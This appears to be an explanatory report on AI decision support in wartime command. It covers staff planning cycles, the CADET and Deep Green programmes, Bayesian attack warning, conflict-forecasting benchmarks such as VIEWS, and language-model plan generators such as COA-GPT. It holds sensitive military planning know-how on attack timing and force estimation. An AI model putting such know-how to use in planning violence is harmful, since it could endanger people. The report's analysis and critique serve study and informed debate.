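# AI advice in wartime command: battle preparation, attack timing and human decision

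## What do wartime planners decide, and where does AI advice enter?

An AI decision support system is software that analyses information or proposes options for a person who decides. It does not carry out the decision. Armed forces use these systems in headquarters, where officers try to work out what an enemy is about to do, how their own side could respond, and when to act. Decision authority is the recognised power to order an action, along with responsibility for the order. It belongs to a commander or, at the top of a state, to a president or cabinet.

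Few commanders prepare such decisions alone. A planning body does most of the preparation. It may be the staff of a brigade (a few thousand soldiers), the much larger staff of a theatre command, or a war cabinet. Military staffs follow a fixed sequence of steps. The US Army calls its version the Military Decision Making Process, and other NATO armies use similar ones.

### One planning cycle

Suppose a brigade has to stop an enemy from crossing a river for three days. The river has a bridge at a town in the north and shallow water in the south. The brigade's staff would go through the following steps.

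The cycle starts when a higher headquarters gives the brigade a mission, stating what it must achieve and why. The staff then works out which tasks follow, which troops are available and how long the preparations may take. Time is short, and US doctrine advises a headquarters to spend no more than a third of it on its own planning, because the units below it need the rest for theirs.

Next, intelligence officers set out several courses of action open to the enemy. A course of action is one complete option for an operation, covering who does what, where, when and why. The officers then single out two. The most likely is the one that best fits what they know, perhaps an armoured assault on the bridge at dawn. The most dangerous is the one that would hurt the brigade most, perhaps a noisy feint at the bridge while the main force wades across in the south at night. A staff that prepares only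 for the most likely attack leaves the brigade exposed if its estimate is wrong.

Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, describes two ways intelligence officers arrive at such an estimate. They reason deductively from the enemy's doctrine and inductively from what the enemy has done in recent operations. Both methods rely on the past, so officers can't use either to predict when an opponent will break with habit. Gallitelli, a major in the Italian Army, cites Germany's mobile offensives from 1939 and Ukraine's resistance in February 2022 as cases that such reasoning handles badly.

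The defenders then draft their own options. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) puts the usual minimum at three, which must differ in some important way, such as the make-up of the force, the place of the main effort or the use of terrain. Our brigade could hold both crossings at the water's edge, blow up the bridge and mass in the south, or counterattack on the near bank after the enemy crosses. At this stage each option is little more than a sketch on a map and a short written statement.

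War-gaming adds detail to the sketched options. Staff officers play each option against the enemy's likely or dangerous course of action, in turns of action, reaction and counteraction. In every turn they estimate things such as when a column arrives, which road it takes, how many vehicles it loses and how much fuel it burns. They record the results in a synchronization matrix, a chart with time periods as columns and functions such as manoeuvre, logistics and intelligence as rows. Kott and colleagues describe a team of three or four people typically taking two to eight hours to do this for a division, which has 12,000 soldiers and over 3,000 weapons to coordinate. The game helps staff find out whether an option is feasible, how well it does against a particular enemy move, and where units depend on each other, even though nobody expects the battle to follow the chart. They might discover,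 for instance, that one option destroys a bridge the brigade's own fuel trucks need.

The commander compares the results and chooses. The staff turns the choice into orders, which contain a start time and decision points, moments when the commander must pick between prepared branches of the plan, usually based on something scouts or sensors can observe. For example, if bridging equipment appears south of the town before midnight, the reserve moves south; otherwise it stays where it is. Wartime command therefore involves repeated decisions about options and timing, many of them made after the fighting has begun and with far less time than the first.

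### Who advises and who decides

In a headquarters, intelligence officers are responsible for assessing the enemy. Planners, who belong to the operations staff, are responsible for developing their own side's options, with help from specialists in fields such as supply, artillery and engineering. The two jobs are best kept separate because people who are attached to a plan tend to misjudge the opposition it will meet. When the staff tests a plan in a war game, the intelligence officer usually plays the enemy and should try to win.

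Legal advisers check proposed targets and methods against the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, the limits a government sets on when and how its military may use force. Usually they can warn a commander against an action but cannot forbid it. The commander may overrule all of the advisers and is responsible for the result.

A war cabinet, a small group of senior ministers around a head of government, decides whether to fight, whether to strike first, what not to attack and when to stop. In the Falklands War of 1982, for example, Margaret Thatcher's war cabinet approved the change in the rules of engagement that allowed a British submarine to sink the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano*. Ministers have to weigh allies, public opinion and the danger of escalation (a step that makes a conflict more violent or wider), none of which appears in a synchronization matrix. They seldom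 share military training or a fixed procedure. A headquarters then plans within the limits the ministers set.

The two bodies also differ in how directly they see the software's output. An officer in a field headquarters may use the software directly and be able to call up the images behind a marker on the map. A minister is more likely to hear a sentence in an intelligence chief's briefing, and may be unable to tell whether a program contributed to it, or how much.

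### Where software enters the cycle

Image recognition and data fusion contribute to the estimate of the enemy. An image-recognition model marks objects such as tanks or launchers in drone and satellite pictures. Data fusion combines those detections with radar tracks, intercepted signals and written reports on one map. The US military's Maven Smart System is the best-known example. The output shows what is where at present, and with what confidence. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, warned in April 2025 that such systems tend to fail in settings that differ from their training data, and that deception or an uneven spread of sensors can skew their inputs. In the river example, a shortage of drones over the southern bank would make the south look quiet.

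The distortion can also come from one's own side. Gallitelli recalls that US forces in Vietnam measured progress by counting enemy dead, and that units inflated the counts to please their superiors. A model trained on those reports would have learned from the inflated counts.

Forecasting models may estimate how soon a column can reach the river, how many losses an assault would cause, or how probable an attack is within the next two days. CSET distinguishes predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about human interactions, for which accurate models and directly observed data are missing. A column's travel time depends on roads, engines and fuel, but its departure time depends on an enemy commander who may not have decided yet, or who may change his mind on learning that the defenders are ready. More computing power helps a great deal in predicting the travel time, but it is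 much less clear that it helps in predicting the departure. Loss estimates fall somewhere in between. They have a physical side, but Gallitelli quotes a 1988 US congressional publication on one such combat model, which held that leadership, morale and tactical competence cannot be put into numbers.

Planners use option generators when they draft and war-game their own courses of action. Some generators propose whole schemes of manoeuvre. Others fill in the hundreds of supporting tasks for a scheme that a human has sketched, so the central idea of the operation still comes from the commander.

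Staff can use large language models, which generate text and answer questions in ordinary language, at every step. An officer may ask one to summarise two hundred overnight reports, find the paragraph in an order that limits artillery fire near the town, or draft the written version of a plan. This breadth is convenient, but according to CSET, systems without well-defined uses can confuse their operators. It adds that language models can present false information with confidence, fabricate justifications and make users more willing to accept a wrong recommendation. Even summarising reports, which looks like clerical work, determines what information in them the commander will not read.

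### Advising and executing

All four kinds of software can advise without executing. A program advises when it produces a map, a probability or a ranked list, and no action follows until a person with decision authority orders it. It executes when its output itself directs a weapon, as when an air-defence gun in automatic mode fires at an incoming missile. States' rules for autonomous weapons deal mainly with execution, although some also cover advice.

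A program that ranks the bridge as the best target gives advice, but if the same ranking is connected directly to an artillery battery, the program is executing the attack. Senior officers stress that they use AI only for advice. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) opens with a March 2026 statement by the US admiral Brad Cooper that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. In the same statement he praised AI tools for turning "processes that used to take hours and sometimes even days into seconds". The two remarks are compatible but in some tension, because an approval that has to keep pace with a process of seconds leaves little time for the arguments between intelligence officer, planner and lawyer that used to fill those hours.

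### CADET

People wanted to speed up this work with machines long before language models. In 1996 the Carnegie Group, a Pittsburgh company, began developing CADET (Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool) with US Army funding. The tool was designed for the most time-consuming step, war-gaming an option in detail.

A planner entered the sketch of a course of action as about 2 to 20 high-level tasks, along with the units on both sides, the passable terrain and a guess at the enemy's activities. CADET broke each task into smaller ones using rules its developers had collected from military experts. Meanwhile, it assigned units and times, searched for routes, estimated losses and supplies, and added the enemy's probable reactions and the friendly counteractions. After about 20 seconds on a laptop, it displayed a plan of up to 500 actions, which the planner could correct.

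CADET's developers rejected game-theoretic methods, which would have computed a strategy for both sides. One reason was that the plan had to follow the commander's concept, and a program that generates its own strategy is hard to hold to someone else's. As a result, CADET could not produce a sophisticated strategy of its own. The developers also did not claim that it found the best plan, and a poor sketch led to a detailed but poor plan.

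To test the quality of CADET's plans, Kott and colleagues had it plan five brigade attack scenarios from earlier Army exercises, for which handwritten human plans existed. A retired officer then edited CADET's plans, changing or deleting no more than 2 to 3% of the entries. Nine judges, mostly serving colonels and lieutenant colonels, graded the plans from 1 to 10 without knowing who or what had produced them. CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the human plans 4.4. A human plan had taken about 16 person-hours and a CADET plan about 0.4.

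This result is impressive for its time, but it does not fully support the developers' conclusion that quality did not suffer. Nine judges each graded four plans, giving 36 grades, or about 18 per side, with a standard deviation of about 2. The experiment could easily have missed a true difference of a whole grade. Presentation may have mattered as much as authorship, since the human plans averaged 3.9 in their original style and, as the reported means imply, about 5 after the experimenters tidied their spelling and abbreviations to make them look machine-made. The time saving is large enough to withstand most objections, although the 16 hours were an estimate from people who knew similar exercises and the 0.4 hours excluded entering the sketch. The most important limitation is that the judges graded only charts, and the plans were never tested against an enemy.

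Officers had trouble reading the synchronization matrix that CADET produced, even though they used the format every day. The developers suspected that such a chart works as shorthand for one's own thinking but conveys someone else's reasoning poorly. If so, a staff that skips the hours of war-gaming also understands the plan less well.

CADET remained a prototype. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) used it in a programme on future command posts, and two Army laboratories connected it to their own tools. The work ended in 2002. CADET influenced RAID, a DARPA programme on predicting enemy moves, which started in 2004 and produced technology that the Army and the Marine Corps adopted.

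### Deep Green

DARPA's next large project covered the battle itself as well as its preparation. In July 2007, the agency invited proposals for Deep Green, a system that would let commanders think ahead, notice when a plan was going wrong and develop alternatives in time, according to Washington Technology's *DARPA seeks industry ideas for 'Deep Green'* (2007). The design had three main parts. Commander's Associate would turn a commander's hand-drawn sketch and spoken remarks into a plan. Blitzkrieg would simulate the many ways the plan could unfold for all sides. Crystal Ball would compare those possible futures with field reports, update their likelihoods, discard the ones that had become impossible and flag approaching decision points. In an interview with AFCEA, a military communications association, the programme manager gave the example of a blown bridge. Any commander knows that nobody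 can cross it afterwards, but the software was supposed to show the later effects too, such as supplies no longer reaching the commander's own troops.

In its solicitation, quoted in Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA’s Commander’s Aid*, DARPA conceded that leaders from the field "generally do not want machine-generated courses of action", but it planned to sponsor work in that direction anyway. In its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010), the agency also promised Congress that Deep Green would reduce the number of staff officers in an operations centre.

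By the end of fiscal 2010 the contractors had built a first prototype of Deep Green, and military operators had tried it in simulated exercises. The budget papers give no scores from these trials. In early 2010 DARPA planned to test the system against a live, thinking opponent and finish transferring it to the Army in fiscal 2011. A year later, DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2011) listed both of these harder steps under fiscal 2012, while annual funding was due to fall from $15.8 million in 2010 to $4.2 million. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2012) then listed Deep Green among the agency's completed programmes to explain a smaller budget request. This status means that research funding had ended, but it doesn't show whether any Army unit ever used Deep Green in the field.

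## How can an AI system estimate when and how strongly an enemy will attack?

A brigade holding a river wants to know whether the enemy will attack, when, and with how many vehicles. Warning intelligence is the work of detecting an enemy's attack preparations early enough for the defender to respond. It can fail through a false alarm, which warns of an attack that was not coming, or a missed attack, which comes without a warning or with one that nobody believes. If a staff sets its software to report fainter signs, it will miss fewer attacks but get more false alarms, so no setting removes both.

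Software can help with every step of "indicators and warning", a method that analysts carried out by hand for decades. War on the Rocks, a US defence site, describes it as a search for traces of hidden intentions and capabilities. Analysts choose which signs to watch for and weight each one by how much it reveals. They use these signs to update a probability of attack, and issue a warning once it is high enough to justify a response.

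### Choosing indicators

An indicator is a sign that becomes more likely when an enemy is preparing to attack. Analysts find indicators by working backwards from the attack to the things the enemy must do first. To cross our river in force, the enemy has to bring up bridging equipment, stock fuel and ammunition near the bank and move medical units forward. *Introducing the Kinetic Predictive Analytic Technique* (Batchelder, 2022) builds such chains of steps from declassified accounts of intelligence successes and failures.

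Most of these signs concern capability, meaning what the enemy could do, and cameras and radar can count part of it. Intention is the decision to attack, which no sensor can observe. Batchelder tries to narrow the gap between the two with the idea of dynamic capability. An armoured brigade has a static capability when parked in its garrison and a dynamic one when driving toward a border, which reveals more about what its leaders want. Movement is better evidence because it uses fuel and makes surprise harder to achieve. It still isn't proof, since brigades also drive toward borders for exercises or to frighten a neighbour.

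Sometimes the enemy has not yet decided whether to attack. A state may mass troops in the hope that the threat alone will make its opponent give in, and attack only if its leaders conclude that the threat has failed. The US warning analyst Cynthia Grabo explains in *Strategic Warning*, an article from the early 1970s, that the date then depends almost entirely on politics, and the attack may come weeks after the army is ready.

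### Weighting them

The weight of an indicator depends on how often it appears before an attack and how often it appears when no attack is coming. The first frequency divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. If field kitchens move forward before 90% of attacks but also in 45% of ordinary weeks, the ratio is only 2, and seeing them is weak evidence of an attack. If bridging equipment moves forward before 90% of attacks and in 5% of ordinary weeks, the ratio is 18. A sign that seldom appears before attacks can still be strong evidence if it is much rarer at other times. If an enemy sends blood supplies to the front before only 20% of attacks but in just 0.5% of ordinary weeks, the ratio is 40. Seeing blood supplies is then stronger evidence than seeing bridging equipment, although not seeing them is very weak evidence that no attack is coming.

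Experts can supply these numbers from judgement, as they did for VRYAN, a Soviet computer model of the 1980s, or a program can learn them from past cases. A program can learn the false-alarm rate fairly easily from the many weeks of peace, but it has few examples from which to learn how often a sign precedes an attack, because most pairs of opponents have fought only a handful of wars, often with different equipment and under different leaders. CSET warns that scarce data on combat limits what AI can predict about it, and that traditional intelligence work, which draws on a richer understanding of the context, can be more valuable.

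### Updating a probability

The base rate is how often an event happens before anyone considers particular evidence. It depends heavily on the period and the area. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), which tests a model of conflict deaths, divides Africa and part of the Middle East into 13,110 squares and finds that 8.9% of them had at least one death in the twelve months to July 2025. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the average month of its training data, which starts in 1990, fewer than 0.4% of such squares had a death from fighting that involved a state. The two figures aren't exactly comparable because they cover different periods, but an analyst who used the yearly figure for a monthly forecast would start far too high.

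Now suppose that the enemy attacks in 2% of comparable weeks, that an alert for bridging equipment appears before 90% of attacks, and that it also appears in 5% of weeks without one. In 1,000 such weeks there would be 20 attacks, and 18 of them would follow an alert. The other 980 weeks would produce 49 false alerts. Of the 67 alerts in total, 18 are genuine, which is about 27%. Bayes' rule gives the same result directly:

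P(attack | alert) = (0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.27

This figure differs from the 90%, which is the share of attacks the system catches. Nearly three out of four alerts are false because quiet weeks are so much more common than attacks. An alert is still very informative, since it raises the probability of an attack more than thirteenfold. A week without an alert lowers that probability from 2% to about 0.2%.

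Several indicators are easier to combine using odds. A probability of 2% means odds of 2 to 98. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 18 gives odds of 36 to 98, which is again a probability of 27%. If another alert with the same error rates arrives from an independent source, such as an intercepted order to a bridging company, the analyst multiplies by 18 again and gets odds of 648 to 98, a probability of about 87%.

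### Double counting

The second multiplication is valid only if the new alert comes from a new observation. If a drone films the bridging trucks, an officer writes a report about the film, and a language model includes the report in the morning summary, the commander has three items but only one observation. The repeats have a likelihood ratio of 1 because they would appear whether the film was right or wrong, so the probability stays at 27%. Software that treats the report as independent evidence would show 87%.

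Partial overlap is more common and harder to notice. An exercise on the far bank might produce both real bridging trucks and real radio orders. If such exercises make the second alert appear in 50% of the cases where the first is false, instead of 5%, the second alert's ratio falls to 0.9 divided by 0.5, or 1.8, and the two alerts together give a probability of about 40%. Similarly, two image-recognition models trained on the same pictures may mistake the same farm machinery for tanks.

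A Bayesian network, which *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) proposes as a forecasting tool, can represent such overlap. It is a diagram of which events influence which others, with a probability table for each event. An analyst can add an exercise to the diagram as a common cause of both alerts, so that the program does not count them as separate confirmations. Someone still has to think of the exercise and estimate how often it would produce each alert.

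Intelligence staffs may never find out how much their sources overlap. According to Grabo, for at least a year before North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, about one report a month claimed that it would attack on a specific date. She suspects that most or all of them may have come from North Korean or Soviet intelligence. A program that treated twelve such reports as independent evidence would have rated an attack as almost certain, even though the reports may have had a common origin.

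### When will the attack come?

The simplest model of timing gives each day the same chance of an attack if none has happened yet. At 3% a day, the probability of 14 days without an attack is 0.97 to the power of 14, or about 65%, which leaves about a 35% chance of an attack within that time. Within 30 days the chance is about 60%. The most likely date for the attack to begin is tomorrow, at only 3%, and the chance falls to about 2% for the fourteenth day. If a commander insists on the most likely day, the date given will have a 97% chance of being wrong.

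Attacks are more likely on some days than others. Grabo lists weather, moonlight, tides and road conditions among the reasons, and many attacks start near dawn. A program can include all of these, for example by lowering the daily chance of attack while mud closes the approaches. But an enemy's habits help less than people hope. After Hungary in 1956 and Berlin in 1961, some analysts had come to expect Soviet operations on Sundays, but the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 began on a Tuesday night.

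Attackers also often fail to start on the day they planned. Grabo cites a study of 162 operations with a planned starting day, of which about 44% started late, 5% early and 51% on schedule. Weather and administrative problems were the most common reasons for delay. Germany postponed its 1916 offensive at Verdun nine times because of the weather. Even a stolen copy of the enemy's order would therefore have given the right date only about half the time. This limits any forecasting system, however good its sensors or models, because the attacker's own planned date is often wrong.

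Grabo argues that the evidence often gets worse as the day of the attack approaches. The signs that are easiest to see, such as large troop movements and supply build-ups, come weeks or months ahead. The last steps (staff conferences, the issue of ammunition and the final orders) leave few traces. Image recognition is therefore likely to contribute most in the early phase. Grabo considers the judgement of whether the enemy is preparing to attack the most reliable, followed by whether the preparations are complete and when they will be, and finally the day of the attack. Japan's experience in 1945 fits this ranking. Its analysts watched Soviet forces build up in the Far East for seven months and correctly concluded that they could attack at any time after 1 August, but the army in Manchuria had no immediate warning when the attack came on the night of 8 August.

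Quiet days after a warning are also evidence against an attack, though weaker than they seem. Suppose a staff thinks there is a 50% chance that the enemy has decided to attack and, if so, a 3% chance of the attack coming each day. After 14 quiet days, the probability that the enemy has decided to attack falls only to about 40%, and the danger has hardly diminished. In 1968, US analysts were most alert to an invasion of Czechoslovakia around 1 August, when the main Soviet deployments were largely complete. When nothing happened in the next few days, they emphasized the threat less in their assessments, although more troops were still arriving. The invasion came on the night of 20 August.

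### How strong will it be?

Estimating strength starts with counting, and a raw count needs two corrections. Some detections are wrong, and some vehicles escape detection:

real vehicles = detections × share of detections that are correct ÷ share of real vehicles found

Suppose the brigade's software marks 120 vehicles across the river, and 80% of the marks are correct, so 96 are real. If the sensors find 60% of the vehicles that are there, the total is about 160. If camouflage has cut that share to 40%, the total is about 240, but the map looks the same. If decoys have instead cut the share of correct marks to 60%, and the sensors still find 60% of the vehicles, the total is about 120. The same 120 marks could therefore represent anywhere from 120 to 240 vehicles, a difference large enough to change the brigade's plan.

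The share of enemy vehicles found is the hardest number to obtain, because nobody has a list of the vehicles that the sensors missed. A developer can measure it on a test range, with friendly vehicles and good weather. In the field, a staff can compare two sensors. If a satellite finds 80 real vehicles and the drones have also found 48 of those, the drones seem to be finding 60%. But both sensors probably miss vehicles under thick trees, in which case the comparison overstates the share found and the estimate of the number of enemy vehicles is too low.

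Even an accurate count of enemy vehicles measures only capability. Tanks need crews, fuel and ammunition, and the number sent to attack depends on the enemy commander's intentions. He may hold half of them back or send them to another front.

### When should the defender act?

A probability becomes useful when the staff knows what it would do at each level. The standard rule compares the cost of preparing with the loss that preparing would prevent. The defender pays the cost C whether or not the attack comes. Without preparation, the avoidable loss L occurs with probability p, so on average it costs p × L. Preparing is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C, that is, when

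p > C / L

If waking the bridge guard and moving the reserve does one-twentieth of the harm it would prevent, it is justified above a 5% probability of attack, and a single alert that raises the probability to 27% is easily enough. If calling up reservists across the country does half the harm it would prevent, the threshold is 50%. The government would then wait at 27% and mobilise at 87%, so counting one drone film twice could set off a mobilisation. Because the threshold depends on the measure, no single probability makes a warning "real", and a staff can respond to the same estimate with some measures and hold back others.

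The rule requires a common unit for fuel, money, territory and lives, and a correct probability. L includes only the loss that preparation can still prevent. Grabo points out that a warning of ten minutes or even three hours leaves political leaders little time to make and carry out new decisions, so for many of their measures L would be close to zero. Because the rule works with averages, a state that could be destroyed in one night may reasonably act well below the threshold.

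The rule also assumes that preparing doesn't change the probability of attack. This assumption often fails in a crisis, because an opponent can see a mobilisation and may be deterred by it or strike sooner. A preemptive attack is one launched in the belief that the enemy is about to strike. The rule can't justify such an attack as just another form of preparation, because attacking makes war certain when it was only possible before.

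Each decision must also be independent of the others, but in practice every false alarm makes the next warning less credible. In the autumn of 1969, a US warning report forecast a North Vietnamese offensive in Laos for eight consecutive weeks. Its writers did not think the forecast was wrong, but they dropped it because readers had begun to question it. They renewed it in January, and the offensive came in mid-February.

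### Calibration and scores

Everything above depends on how well the system's probabilities are calibrated, meaning how closely they match outcomes. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance should happen about 30% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts. If a perfectly calibrated system gives a 30% chance of attack on ten occasions, there is about a 92% chance that between one and five attacks will happen, so ten cases can hardly distinguish a good system from a mediocre one.

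Besides being well calibrated, a useful forecast is sharp, meaning that it concentrates its probability on a narrow range of outcomes. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple benchmark that draws its forecast for every country from the past 20 years of data on all countries. It should be well calibrated globally, but it is nearly useless for any particular country because it gives Norway and Sudan the same forecast.

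The Brier score measures both qualities for yes-or-no questions. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) warns that a low score alone does not establish how much a model has learned about individual questions, so it compares each score with the base rate. This matters a great deal for rare events. If attacks happen in 2% of weeks, someone who answers "2%" every week has a Brier score of about 0.02, which is close to perfect even though their forecasts never signal a higher risk before an attack.

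### How well do conflict forecasts perform?

Researchers at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University develop a public system called the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS). It forecasts how many people will die in armed conflict each month, for every country and for squares of about 55 by 55 kilometres in Africa and the Middle East. According to PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), the British, German and Canadian governments use the forecasts for internal planning, but rarely tell the researchers how. Canada's defence department and armed forces also run their own forecasting challenge, with VIEWS as a technical partner.

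PRIO reports that VIEWS correctly named seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of the ten in 2023. This is useful for an aid agency deciding where to send supplies. But wars tend to continue from one year to the next, so someone who copied the previous year's list would probably get several right too. A harder test is whether a model improves on a forecast based only on the recent past.

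The VIEWS team has organised competitions to test how well models can forecast deaths in conflict. In an early one, teams had to predict changes in the number of deaths. Even very sophisticated models failed to predict outbreaks in previously peaceful places, as Hegre and colleagues recall, and most entries did worse than a model that always predicted no change. For the 2023/24 challenge, 13 teams used data up to April 2024 to forecast July 2024 to June 2025, so nobody could know the answers. Each team could submit up to 1,000 possible death tolls for every place and month, instead of a single number. Because 87% of country-months have no deaths, the single most likely outcome is nearly always peace. The organisers wanted a full distribution because it can also show a small chance of a catastrophe.

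The main score was the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score from yes-or-no events to quantities. It compares the whole predicted distribution with the actual number and rises as more probability lies far from that number, so lower scores are better.

Mittermaier and colleagues, from the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich, entered a model with two parts. One estimates the probability of any deaths in a square in a given month. The other estimates how many deaths there would be if there were any. If the first part gives 5%, then 50 of the 1,000 possible outcomes come from the second part, and the other 950 are zeros.

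The team compared its main model with simple benchmarks on the years 2018 to 2023. One benchmark predicts zero deaths everywhere, always. The model's scores were better in every year, but the size of the advantage varied:

| Year | Munich model | Zero deaths everywhere | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.101 | 0.115 | 12% |
| 2021 | 0.925 | 0.940 | 2% |
| 2022 | 1.127 | 1.138 | 1% |
| 2023 | 0.215 | 0.224 | 4% |

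The score of the zero benchmark equals the average number of deaths per square and month, so the table also shows that 2022 was about ten times as deadly as 2019. The model's advantage nearly vanished in the worst years, when a few enormous death tolls dominated the average. Mittermaier and colleagues argue from simulations that small differences in score probably reflect sizable differences in quality, since almost all squares are peaceful and any model gets those right. That seems fair, but it is still a concern that the scores improved least in the years when a warning would have mattered most.

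In February 2025, partway through the real forecasting period, PRIO reported that a benchmark was leading the rankings for both countries and squares. This benchmark uses the past twelve months as its forecast for the months that follow. In a later evaluation, the Munich models ranked first among all contributions for the squares, but that alone does not show that they overtook the benchmark. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) presents HydraNet, a model that uses only the pattern of past violence. It outperformed a 2020 version of VIEWS that also had political, economic and geographic data. The history of a conflict evidently contains most of the information these systems can use.

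Forecasting models are therefore better at predicting where violence will occur than when. Mittermaier and colleagues say this of their own model and of others. In one square in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, more than 99% of their model's predicted outcomes were zero deaths, but many people died. Elsewhere the model showed a raised risk next to an active conflict, and nothing happened. *The geometry of conflict* (2026), which tests another model against VIEWS, uses a six-month forecast horizon because three months may be too short for a warning system and twelve probably exceeds what such models can reliably predict.

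The models forecast deaths per month, so these scores don't measure how well they can predict the day of an attack. Even a perfectly calibrated 60% probability for a month could mean only 3% on each day. The models also learn from thousands of cases of recurring violence, mostly in places where people were already fighting, so they are worst at predicting a first strike by one state on another after years of peace. Planners can use them to identify dangerous regions and estimate roughly how bad the violence could get, which helps them decide where to keep reserves and collect more intelligence.

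### Language models as forecasters

Language models can use evidence that VIEWS does not use, such as speeches, negotiations and rumours of troop movements. Their general forecasting has improved quickly. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had Brier scores between 0.208 and 0.227, not much better than always answering 50%. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports a score of 0.135 for OpenAI's later model o3. That is better than a human crowd's 0.149 in one earlier study and worse than a score of 0.121 in another, but the comparison is rough because the questions and their difficulty differed. All the models in the o3 test did better on politics than on economics. Newer models may well do better, but an average score over hundreds of questions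 about elections, laws and prices is weak evidence of how well a model can predict a surprise attack.

Another problem with testing a model on past wars is that its training data may include how they ended, and telling it to ignore that information does not reliably work. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, avoided this problem by using the war that began in the Middle East in late February 2026, after all the models they tested had finished training. They chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March and gave the models only news published up to each one. They asked 42 questions that could later be checked against events, and five open-ended ones.

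Some models predicted escalation before the fighting began. The models reasoned most reliably about economics and logistics, such as the effects of attacks on oil facilities, and less consistently about political signals among many actors. This matches the division between capability and intention, since they did better with supplies and prices than with what leaders would decide. Their early predictions tended toward rapid containment, then shifted toward a longer war as news came in. Li and colleagues explicitly call this a case study of reasoning, not a forecasting benchmark. The 42 questions all concern the first week of one war, so a model that was wrong about that war would get many of them wrong together.

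Another forecast from the same war became much more famous. On 25 February, The Jerusalem Post asked four chatbots for the day of a hypothetical US strike on Iran and repeatedly pressed them to narrow their answers. *xAI's Grok accurately predicts Feb 28 US-Israel strikes on Iran* (Çıtak, 2026) reports that Grok named 28 February, ChatGPT 3 March, Gemini 4 to 6 March and Claude 7 or 8 March. The United States and Israel struck on 28 February, and people online said Grok had predicted the war.

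Grok reasonably tied its date to the outcome of talks in Geneva. But the four chatbots' answers together covered seven of the eleven days from 26 February to 8 March, so if a strike came in that period, one of them was more likely than not to appear to have predicted the date. Grok had also described a limited US strike, while the actual attack was a joint operation that began a regional war. Pressing the chatbots for a single day also discarded the most useful part of any answer, the probability the model gave to the other days and to no strike. Testing whether a chatbot can date attacks would require collecting such probabilities in advance for dozens of crises, including those that end without an attack.

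## How do staffs use AI to draft a battle plan and choose its timing?

Once a staff has an estimate of the enemy, it drafts its own courses of action and sets a time to begin. CADET could only fill in the details of a plan sketched by a human, but option generators built on language models can start from the mission and propose the main idea of the operation as well as the details.

### How an option generator works

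Planners give an AI program the mission, the terrain, the forces on both sides and any doctrine the plan has to follow. The program returns several candidate plans, and a simulation or a second program called a critic scores them. The planners then correct the plan they like best or ask for new ones.

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes an early example from the US Army Research Laboratory. The system, also called COA-GPT, used GPT-4 Turbo, a general-purpose language model of the time, without extra military training. Its instructions required one command for every friendly unit and included little doctrine beyond the names of six forms of manoeuvre, four offensive tasks and three defensive tasks.

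The test mission was to take 16 units across a river with four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. The researchers gave the model a description of the map and the type and position of every unit on both sides. The model returned each plan as a name, a short account of the strategy and a list of commands. A command could either move a unit to a point, attacking anything on the way, or send it to engage a particular enemy unit. A modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II then simulated the plan. A plan gained 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit that died or retreated over a bridge.

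Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans for each version of COA-GPT and simulated each plan ten times in StarCraft II. The game is mostly deterministic, so the repeats add little information, and each version's averages are effectively based on five plans.

The researchers also tested two rounds of human feedback, using the same wording every time. The first round asked for both aviation units to attack the enemy's aviation. The second asked for the scouts alone to take one bridge, and for the other ground units to split into two groups and advance on the enemy's two artillery units. Scores rose and varied less with each round. The best version's average score was 3.4% lower than that of a human expert who played the scenario 15 times. But the second request specifies most of the plan, so the improvement reflects the tactical skill of the person who wrote it as much as the model's ability.

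COA-GPT lost more units than either the human expert or the older AI methods in the comparison. Goecks and Waytowich suspect this was because its units followed a single command from start to finish, while the human could steer them throughout the battle. The scoring partly hid these losses, because a unit that crosses a bridge, destroys one enemy unit and then dies still adds 10 points. Gallitelli compares the count of enemy losses with the body counts of Vietnam, and warns that it may favour attrition over an encirclement that avoids unnecessary fighting. He also objects that the simulation has no friction or fog of war, since the program has the exact position of every unit. COA-GPT showed that a language model could turn a mission into executable orders within seconds, but only against an enemy that mostly stayed in place and whose positions were known.

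Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, propose a more complete design. Park works at South Korea's defence ministry and Kim at its defence research agency. In their system, a language model extracts the stated and implied tasks from the higher headquarters' order. Other programs map the terrain, roads, weather and enemy units. Solid lines show units that sensors have found, and dashed lines show where others may be, based on the enemy's doctrine, such as artillery behind a hill. The system then generates options, war-games them and compares their probability of success, expected losses and reliability. It also has to show how it reached each result to the commander, who makes the decision.

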